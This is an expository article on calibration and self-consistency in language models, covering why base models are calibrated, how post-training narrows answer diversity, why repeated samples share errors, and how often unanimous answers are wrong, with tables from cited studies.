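Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. If we consider only whether the favourite answer is right, the average loss is

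−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.70 nats.

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.67. A simple adjustment can therefore improve a miscalibrated model, and good training should already have made that adjustment.

The full argument has three steps, with different levels of support:

1. A model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
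2. Pre-training has already made all the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, though an earlier theorem about neural networks gives it some support.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. To give fewer "Paris" answers, for example, a model has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has named any city. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the change if the model already had an estimate of how likely it was to end up at its favourite answer. They don't prove that training would find this circuit.

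The third step requires the model to know only which answers it is likely to give, not which answer is right. The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. RLHF, DPO and training on checked answers may break the calibration, because they don't minimise the cross-entropy loss. Step-by-step reasoning may break it too, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

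### Testing the prediction with 50 samples per question

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The questions were trivia from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and maths problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, most of them at competition level. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. For every question, the researchers drew 50 samples at temperature 1 and compared the agreement rate with how often the most common answer was right.

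Nearly all base models, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

The most detailed study of post-training compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same loss as pre-training and DPO doesn't. But the study covers only one model family and doesn't test DPO without SFT.

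The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on was trained to predict its model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Where an add-on predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This is a correlation on one set of problems, GSM8K, but the theory predicted it in advance.

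Post-training and reasoning don't always push agreement too high. Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the alternatives. A model that gave the right answer in 60% of samples on each problem would have an agreement rate of 0.6, even though its most common answer was right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

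The good calibration results for base models apply only to questions similar to their training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect poor calibration on questions about common misconceptions.

Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report in 2023 also found that base models were well calibrated and that post-training made calibration worse. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the tests used the probabilities of individual tokens, such as the letters of multiple-choice options, rather than repeated free-text answers.

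### Where in training the variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety through the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checked answers. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. A third group of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

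The study drew 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6, across 15 tasks ranging from maths and code to summaries and stories. It measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers, excluding any reasoning. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
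|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning restored a little diversity in Think, mainly on code and summaries, but removed more from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had more room to recover because it had so little diversity left by then. The recipe also had no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

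The study measured variety and not calibration, so the large loss during SFT doesn't necessarily mean overconfidence or conflict with the good calibration of the Mistral SFT model. SFT teaches a model to imitate example responses, so if those are uniform, the model's responses will be too. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct's examples came from more sources, but its smaller loss also partly reflects diversity regained after Think's collapse, because its SFT stage started from the Think SFT model.

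Part of the loss in diversity came from removing bad answers. To separate out this part, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity again among only the correct responses. If diversity drops just as much among those responses, removing errors can't explain the drop.

| Task | Share of the loss due to removing wrong responses | Share due to narrowing among correct responses |
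|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 17% | 83% |
| Maths (three sets) | 36–43% | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 62% | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Over 90% | Under 10% |

Less variety among correct responses doesn't necessarily change the agreement rate. Two correct solutions to a maths problem have the same final answer and differ only in wording or method. A model can lose that variety without becoming more likely to repeat a wrong answer.

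### When is narrower agreement justified?

A model that has learned the right answer should give it consistently. On GSM8K, a single response was right 56% of the time from Olmo 3's base model and 93% of the time from Olmo 3 Think. A majority vote over 16 samples added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy but only 0.4 to Think's. Most of Think's samples agreed because they were correct, so a fall in entropy or diversity is not by itself evidence of overconfidence.

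Distinguishing warranted from unwarranted narrowing requires comparing the agreement rate with accuracy on the same questions, before and after post-training. Suppose a base model's average agreement rate is 60% and its majority answer is right 60% of the time. If both rise to 80%, the narrowing is warranted. If agreement rises to 90% but accuracy rises only to 70%, then 20 points of the 30-point increase in agreement are unwarranted.

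Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If agreement is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and the model gets 70% right in both halves, average agreement matches accuracy even though the model is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues use positive calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, takes only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, and adds up the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

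Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether greater accuracy justifies the added confidence. They compared the base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. When both versions received the same plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. When the post-trained models used the chat format that people normally use, their accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the base models' and their calibration error was 15.8 points higher. The increase in calibration error suggests that confidence rose more than accuracy did.

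The size of the effect varied widely. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the chat format for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. A model that was certain of every answer and got 42% of them wrong would score about the same as Gemma. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the probabilities of the option letters and did not draw samples, but for one-token answers those probabilities roughly equal the agreement rate with unlimited samples at temperature 1.

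Training on checked answers can also make a model overconfident. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so at least part of the added confidence was unwarranted. However, they did not measure confidence by agreement among samples.

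A model can be trained on its own majority answers without anyone checking them. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports one such experiment, in which the average agreement rate on AMC competition problems rose from 0.68 to 0.81, while majority-vote accuracy on four hard benchmarks improved by only 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Agreement seems to have risen much more than accuracy, but that could still be an improvement if the model started out underconfident, as base models often are when they reason.

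If a model still gets a question wrong after training, greater accuracy can't justify a narrower range of answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the distinct final answers that Llama and Qwen models gave to maths problems during reinforcement learning, and compared these counts with those from an equal number of samples from the starting models. The models gave fewer distinct answers during training, even on problems where every answer so far had been wrong. Since there were no correct answers to reinforce on these problems, Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from problems the models had solved. However, the starting models and the models in training may have left different problems unsolved, which could account for some of the difference.

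Post-training can make failures more consistent too. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, gave Gemma-4-31B 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a suitable product:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0% of tasks | 26% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30% |
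| Always failed | 12.4% | 44% |

The post-trained model was more likely than the base model to succeed on a single attempt, but it also failed every attempt on far more tasks. Gemma-4 showed the strongest effect of the four model families studied, and the base model had extra software to help it use tools. Failing a task every time also doesn't necessarily mean the model repeated the same answer, because it could buy a different wrong product each time.

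## Are repeated samples from one model independent evidence?

The formulas for small samples treat a model's responses as independent draws, like tosses of a biased coin. The draws are independent once the model, prompt and settings are fixed, but they all come from the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they share the same misconceptions. A post-trained model can fail the same task 128 times in a row, and those failures don't look like 128 separate pieces of evidence.

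### Why independent draws have correlated errors

Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions. On three quarters of them it is right 90% of the time, and on the rest only 10%, so it is right 70% of the time overall. On any one question, the first answer doesn't affect the second. But the user doesn't know which kind of question it is, and the first answer is evidence about that. If the first answer is right, the second is right 87% of the time. If the first is wrong, the second is right only 30% of the time.

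Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, also model each attempt as an independent coin toss, weighted by the problem's hidden success rate. In logs of repeated attempts, they found almost no dependence between attempts on the same problem beyond what the success rate explains, so the correlation between attempts comes from differences in success rate between problems.

Agreement between samples from one model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and five people who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently all say yes, they are right 98.6% of the time. Five identical answers from the model are right only 75% of the time, and so are a hundred, because the model favours the right answer on three quarters of the questions. The extra samples only make it more certain which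 answer the model favours.

### When the shared error is a number

With numerical answers, the shared part of the error can be a separate term:

answer = truth + shared error + noise.

The shared error is the same in every draw on a question and varies between questions, while the noise is new in each draw. Suppose both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 10 for the shared error and 4 for the noise. On a typical question, the model's answers scatter by about 4 units around a value that is about 10 units from the truth.

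A *t* interval calculated from the samples accounts only for the noise, because the shared error moves all the samples together and doesn't affect the differences between them. The average of *n* samples has an error variance of 100 + 16/*n*, but the interval is based on only 16/*n*. With five samples, the real error is typically √(103.2/3.2), or 5.7, times as large as the interval implies. This reduces the 95% interval's multiplier of 2.776 to an effective 2.776/5.7 = 0.49. The *t* distribution for five samples has 35% of its area within 0.49 of the centre, so the interval contains the true value only about 35% of the time.

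| Samples | Typical half-width of the 95% *t* interval | Half-width that would contain the truth 95% of the time | How often the *t* interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 19.9 | 35% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 19.8 | 22% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 19.7 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 6% |

At every size, the *t* interval contains the model's own long-run average 95% of the time, as it should. More samples narrow it around that average, which is usually the wrong value.

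More data can make the intervals around any biased estimate less likely to contain the true value. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026), a standard method for small surveys produced 95% intervals that contained the full survey's result 85.8% of the time with 50 respondents but only 81.9% of the time with 800, because the intervals narrowed while the bias did not shrink.

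### How many independent samples are they worth?

The effective sample size is the number of fully independent answers, each with its own separate error, whose average would be as accurate as the average of the *n* samples. One answer has an error variance of 100 + 16 = 116, so the average of *m* fully independent answers would have a variance of 116/*m*. Setting this equal to 100 + 16/*n* gives

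*m* = 116 / (100 + 16/*n*).

The correlation between the errors of two draws on the same question is the shared fraction of the variance, *r* = 100/116 = 0.86. Written in terms of *r*, the effective sample size is

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five samples are worth 1.12 independent answers, and a hundred are worth 1.16. As *n* grows, the value approaches 1/*r*, which also rounds to 1.16, so no number of samples from this model is worth two independent answers. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for people from the same household, whose answers tend to resemble each other.

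We can't determine *r* from the samples for one question. Suppose a model's estimates of a bridge's length average 500 metres. The samples would look the same whether the bridge is 500 metres long and the estimates have no shared error, or it is 520 metres long and they have a shared error of −20 metres. Estimating the size of the shared error requires many questions with known answers, and even then the result is an average that may not apply to the next question.

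Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured this kind of correlation for right-or-wrong outcomes in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open-weight models judge whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times at temperature 0.7. On the subset with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

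Ignoring the correlation between ratings made the results badly overconfident. Zhang and Martinez estimated each model's false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, with a method that assumes independent ratings. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the 95% intervals never contained the rate calculated from human labels. On the balanced data, adding a single parameter for the correlation raised coverage to 90%, averaged over the intervals for the false-acceptance rate and those for the share of right answers.

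*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. About 80% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none. The median correlation between runs was 0.74, which makes five runs worth about 1.3 independent ones for estimating accuracy on new problems. Treating all 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for that purpose. For estimating accuracy on only those 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because differences between problems cause no error when no other problems matter. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made them less alike.

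Showing that repeated samples share an error requires the correlation between their errors, which can be calculated only if the true values are known. A high correlation between the answers is not enough. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between responses. Perfect forecasts would also vary mostly between responses, since different responses call for different forecasts.

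### How often do intervals from repeated answers contain the truth?

Direct tests are rare. The most useful data come from *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, in which Brenne and Meske (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight questions 30 times each. Five were Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity such as the number of units of blood donated per day. The other three gave historical figures for an unnamed company and asked for a share price or subscriber count in 2024.

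Brenne and Meske were studying whether averaging reduces error, so they didn't calculate intervals from the samples. Their published standard deviations and errors make it possible to do so. A 95% *t* interval for the average of 30 answers is the average plus or minus 0.37 standard deviations. A 95% prediction interval, which gives a range for one further answer from the model, is the average plus or minus 2.08 standard deviations. The last column shows how often the truth fell within the 90% intervals that the models themselves stated with each answer:

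| Model | *t* interval contains the truth | Prediction interval contains the truth | Stated 90% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 66% |

The *t* intervals contained the true value in only 6 of 24 cases, or 25%. The clearest shared error was in Claude's estimates of an online retailer's average share price. The actual figure was $184.63, and all 30 estimates were too low, by $41.63 on average, so averaging them did not reduce the error. Their standard deviation was only $6.61, so the *t* interval extended $2.47 either side of their mean.

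The prediction intervals contained the true value in 22 of the 24 cases, mainly because the individual answers varied a lot. Intervals from a model with less noise would contain it less often. In the example with a shared error of 10 and noise of 4, a prediction interval from 30 samples would contain the true value only 59% of the time. Some of the successful intervals were also too wide to be useful, such as Gemini's interval for the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, which ran from about −$8 trillion to $12 trillion.

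Eight questions are too few for a reliable coverage rate, and the three models answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. The reference answers to the Fermi problems are also partly estimates, so some apparent misses may be due to errors in those answers.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, offer indirect evidence from 500 Fermi problems whose answers are powers of ten. For GPT-4o mini, they built intervals from the probabilities the model assigned to different whole-number exponents, adding exponents in order of probability until they reached the target. These intervals show roughly what unlimited one-token samples would show, with no sampling error:

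| Target | Intervals the model stated | Intervals from its answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The answer distribution was nearly wide enough for a 90% interval but much too narrow for a 99% one. About one in ten true answers fell where the model had assigned almost no probability. Epstein and colleagues describe fitting a temperature to training questions, which may have improved the probability-based intervals.

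Stated intervals are still too narrow in newer models. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested forecasts by models that could search for information, and the 90% intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the outcome 79.1% of the time. Epstein and colleagues propose that each run reflects only a random part of the full range a model would treat as plausible. If so, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound across repeated runs would recover the full range. But that range still comes from the model and can be centred on the wrong value.

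An interval can also pass a coverage test without being checked against the truth. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports that 90% intervals for two Llama models had 90% to 92% coverage. Those intervals were meant to contain the models' own sampled answers, so their coverage doesn't measure any error those answers share.

### More votes for the same wrong answer

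Categorical answers can't be averaged, but the model's weights can make a wrong answer the most likely one in every draw, just as they can shift every numerical estimate. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives the right one. A majority vote is then wrong 68% of the time with 5 samples, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

Voting helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on the others. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick found that the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples.

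The effective sample size measures how precisely repeated attempts estimate accuracy across many questions. It doesn't apply when estimating the answer distribution for one question, where all *n* draws count in full.

### Do wrong answers agree more than independent votes would?

If draws are independent once the question is fixed, the model's preferences on each question should be enough to explain how strongly its wrong answers agree. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on questions for which they had several batches of samples. Their method works as follows:

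1. Take a batch whose most common answer is wrong, record its agreement rate and set it aside.
2. Use the other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are divided.
3. Simulate new batches by drawing independent votes with those probabilities.
4. Keep the simulated batches whose most common answer is also wrong, and calculate their average agreement rate.
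5. Divide the average simulated rate by the average observed rate.

Setting the batch aside keeps its own samples from being used to predict its agreement. Zhang and colleagues call the final ratio "mechanical coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval. A ratio of 1 means independent votes with fixed preferences would agree as much as the real samples did. A lower ratio means the real samples agreed more than such votes would.

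They applied the method to Ding's data on three sizes of GPT-4.1, and to new samples from five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 122 billion parameters:

| Models | GPQA Diamond (four options) | AIME (open answers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

For the open-weight models, fixed preferences explain essentially all the agreement, but the agreement can still be misleading. When Gemma 4 31B's majority answer on GPQA Diamond was wrong, an average of about 93% of the samples gave that answer, and the simulated votes agreed just as strongly. The model's preference for a wrong answer is enough to produce a wrong consensus, even if no sample influences another.

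The ratios slightly above 1 are an artefact. The preferences are estimated from only three other batches of 32 samples, and noise makes them look more concentrated than they are. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on artificial data generated from independent votes. The ratios again came out slightly above 1, within 0.01 of the real ones. The same check on the GPT-4.1 data gave ratios of 1.00 to 1.03, so this artefact can't explain why the real ratios there were much lower.

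A more likely explanation is that the GPT-4.1 batches used different prompts, since Ding's data came from 53 students who each wrote their own. Suppose half of the prompts lead a model to give one wrong answer 90% of the time, and the other half do the same for a different wrong answer. Every batch then has an agreement rate of about 0.9. But preferences pooled over many batches are split evenly between the two answers, and 50 votes drawn from them have an average agreement rate of only 0.56. The ratio of the pooled rate to the batch rate is about 0.6, even though the draws within each batch are independent.

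Two results fit this explanation. On both benchmarks, the ratio was lowest for GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step reasoning, which had nearly seven batches per question. The other combinations had about two and a half, so their estimates pooled fewer prompts. Zhang and colleagues also simulated preferences that varied from batch to batch. On AIME, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement, so such variation could account for the whole gap, although the simulation overshot.

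The data don't show whether the prompts or the models are responsible for the gap. All the GPT-4.1 results come from the students' varied prompts, with 50 samples per batch and no record of the exact model version. All the open-weight results come from a single fixed procedure, with 32 samples per batch at temperature 0.7. Differences in accuracy alone don't explain the gap, because Qwen3.5-122B was right in 22% of its AIME samples, within the GPT-4.1 family's range of 12% to 38%, and still had a ratio of 1.04. Separating the two explanations would require several batches per question from GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt. Ding reran GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt, drawing 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, and its average agreement rate was again 0.89. But Zhang and colleagues' method needs at least two batches per question, so it can't be applied to Ding's single batch of 20.

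### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in a process, such as the roll of a die, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Learning more can reduce epistemic uncertainty but doesn't remove aleatoric uncertainty. The two kinds correspond poorly to the uncertainty that resampling shows and the uncertainty it misses, respectively.

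| Source of uncertainty | Usual label | Does resampling show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between tokens | Aleatoric | Yes |
| The model doesn't know, and divides its probability among several answers | Epistemic | Yes |
| The model has learned a falsehood and gives it every time | Epistemic | No |
| The outcome is unpredictable, like next year's share price | Aleatoric | Only if the model's answers vary accordingly |

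If a model lacks the information to answer a question about a city and its samples name several different ones, its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. But once the model's weights are fixed, each sample is a random draw, so the same spread also looks aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance. If a model gives nearly the same share price forecast in every sample, the samples show neither the randomness of the market nor the model's lack of knowledge. Resampling measures how much a model's answers vary, and either kind of uncertainty can cause that variation.

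Researchers also apply the labels differently. Zhou and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the randomness of repeated runs and "epistemic" for the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited set of problems. By their definition, a larger benchmark reduces epistemic uncertainty even if the model stays the same.

Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, abandon the distinction, arguing that it is often unclear and makes no difference to many applications, and that papers which keep it generally calculate the underlying probabilities and entropies the same way for both kinds of uncertainty. They recommend stating which parts of the process vary and which stay fixed. In ordinary resampling, only the random choice of tokens varies, while the prompt and weights stay the same.

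## How often is unanimous or near-unanimous agreement wrong?

A model can give the same answer in every sample and still be wrong. Measuring how often this happens requires an answer key, and studies that have used one report error rates from about 1% to 71%. The rates differ mainly because some questions are much harder for the models than others, but also because researchers calculate different percentages.

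Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) give enough data in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* to compare these percentages. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets, three from professional finance exams and one of calculations from financial tables (FinQA). The models answered each question in its original form and in three altered versions, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. Answers counted as consistent if a score calculated from their entropy was at least 0.8.

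| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Not consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

In these data, 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, but only 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong. The 5.8% is the relevant figure for a user deciding whether to trust a consistent answer. The 60% is the share of errors that a filter would miss if it accepted only the consistent answers. That filter would still lower the error rate among accepted answers by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

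These are not quite rates for repeated samples, because altering a question can produce disagreement that plain resampling would not. In the condition closest to resampling, which used the same question with different instructions for reasoning, about 5% of all answers were consistent and wrong, similar to the rate for the alterations overall.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova call the pattern structural because the number of consistent errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, this follows from the scoring. Four answers that split three to one score 0.59, four identical answers score 1, and no score falls between them, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same questions. They also report that 78% of the consistent errors repeated an identical wrong answer in every version, but that is the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice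 questions (942 of 1,213).

### Errors that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, introduced the term self-consistent error. They first took each model's greedy answer and had Llama-3.1-70B grade it against the reference answer. (A manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.) For each wrong answer they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, the error was self-consistent. These are the counts for TriviaQA:

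| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
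| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or even increase as models grow, but this holds only if the comparison starts from the smallest models. Those models probably make few such errors because they seldom repeat any answer 15 times. From 7 or 8 billion parameters upwards, self-consistent errors fell by 21% for Llama and 26% for Qwen. Other errors fell by more than half, so the share of errors that were self-consistent kept rising.

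The low temperature makes the counts of self-consistent errors higher than they would be at temperature 1. By the exact bound for unanimous batches, 15 identical samples show that the answer has a probability of at least 0.82 at temperature 0.5. If the model is choosing between two one-token answers, the equivalent lower bound at temperature 1 is only 0.68. The counts also depend on the number of samples, dropping steeply over the first few and levelling off after about ten.

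Some of these errors repeat common misconceptions. Asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, one model always answered aluminium, as many blogs do, but the correct answer is magnesium. In another case the model confused a new moon with a full moon, saying that a new moon appears when the Earth is between the moon and the sun. Tan and colleagues give these as examples and did not trace the errors to training data.

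### Why semantic entropy fails on these errors

Tan and colleagues tested how well existing methods catch self-consistent errors, using two kinds of test set. One combined self-consistent errors with an equal number of right answers, and the other combined inconsistent errors with an equal number of right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the inconsistent errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones.

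The low score follows from the choice of errors. If every wrong answer in a test has zero entropy, a right answer with any entropy looks more uncertain than all of them, which counts as zero. A right answer with zero entropy ties with them, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers were also unanimous.

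Two of the eight semantic entropy results were slightly above 0.5, probably because Tan and colleagues followed Kuhn and colleagues' original method. That method uses likelihoods and doesn't always give a unanimous batch a score of exactly zero.

The results for other detectors are more informative, because agreement is not what those detectors measure. P(True) asks the model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability it gives to "true". A probe is a small network trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activations. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

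| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors. Part of the drop for token probabilities also follows from how these errors are defined, since a model will repeat an answer it assigns a high probability. The probes had labelled examples of this type of error, and their scores still fell by 0.10 to 0.14. But they stayed well above chance, so the activations contain some information about errors that is missing from the samples.

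A real set of questions produces both self-consistent and inconsistent errors, so a detector's overall score depends on the mix. On TriviaQA, 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were self-consistent. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on those errors and 0.92 on the rest, which gives a weighted average of about 0.84. If the self-consistent share were 32%, as it was for the 70B model, the same two scores would average 0.79. A detector based on agreement can therefore get worse as a model improves, because a larger share of the remaining errors can be self-consistent, and it detects those barely better than chance.

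Tan and colleagues do not report how many correct answers were unanimous, so their counts can't show how often a unanimous answer is wrong.

### High agreement on hard science questions

Ding's audit of GPT-4.1 models, for which students drew 265,000 samples in all, does allow that calculation. These are the results for GPQA Diamond, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Model | Wrong overall | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
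|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, with a 95% interval of 40% to 56%. Accepting only those answers would barely improve on accepting every answer. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini, which was about as accurate but whose samples agreed less often.

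The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond to 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME.

Many of the confident errors recurred with different prompts. Ding defines a confident error as at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of samples correct. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident error, and on half of the questions, at least one student did.

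A model's samples can also agree on a letter because of its position in the list. Ding took 48 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and ran them with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority vote chose the same option in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever option was there. A high agreement rate in one order is therefore weak evidence of how firmly the model favours the content of the chosen option.

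Shuffling also lowered accuracy, from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. This drop is harder to interpret because the correct letters were balanced at the start, so avoiding D should reduce accuracy about as much before shuffling as after it. The intervals overlap, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

Ding then gave 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models, sampling each model ten times per question. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest agreement among its samples but got about two fewer questions right than Sonnet. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance.

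Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key could explain that overlap. Ding notes that some GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the listed answer is B but all four models answered D.

In the student data, prompts varied and model versions were not recorded. Students may also have shared code, and responses that the software could not read counted as wrong. Ding's rerun with a fixed prompt and a known version addresses some of these problems. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), and each model was right on 48% of the questions. The correlation between agreement and correctness was again lower for GPT-4.1, at 0.35 against 0.41, but with 48 questions that gap could easily be due to chance.

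*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts, rather than across repeated samples of the same prompt. Among models with similar benchmark knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause these mistakes.

### When voting makes answers worse

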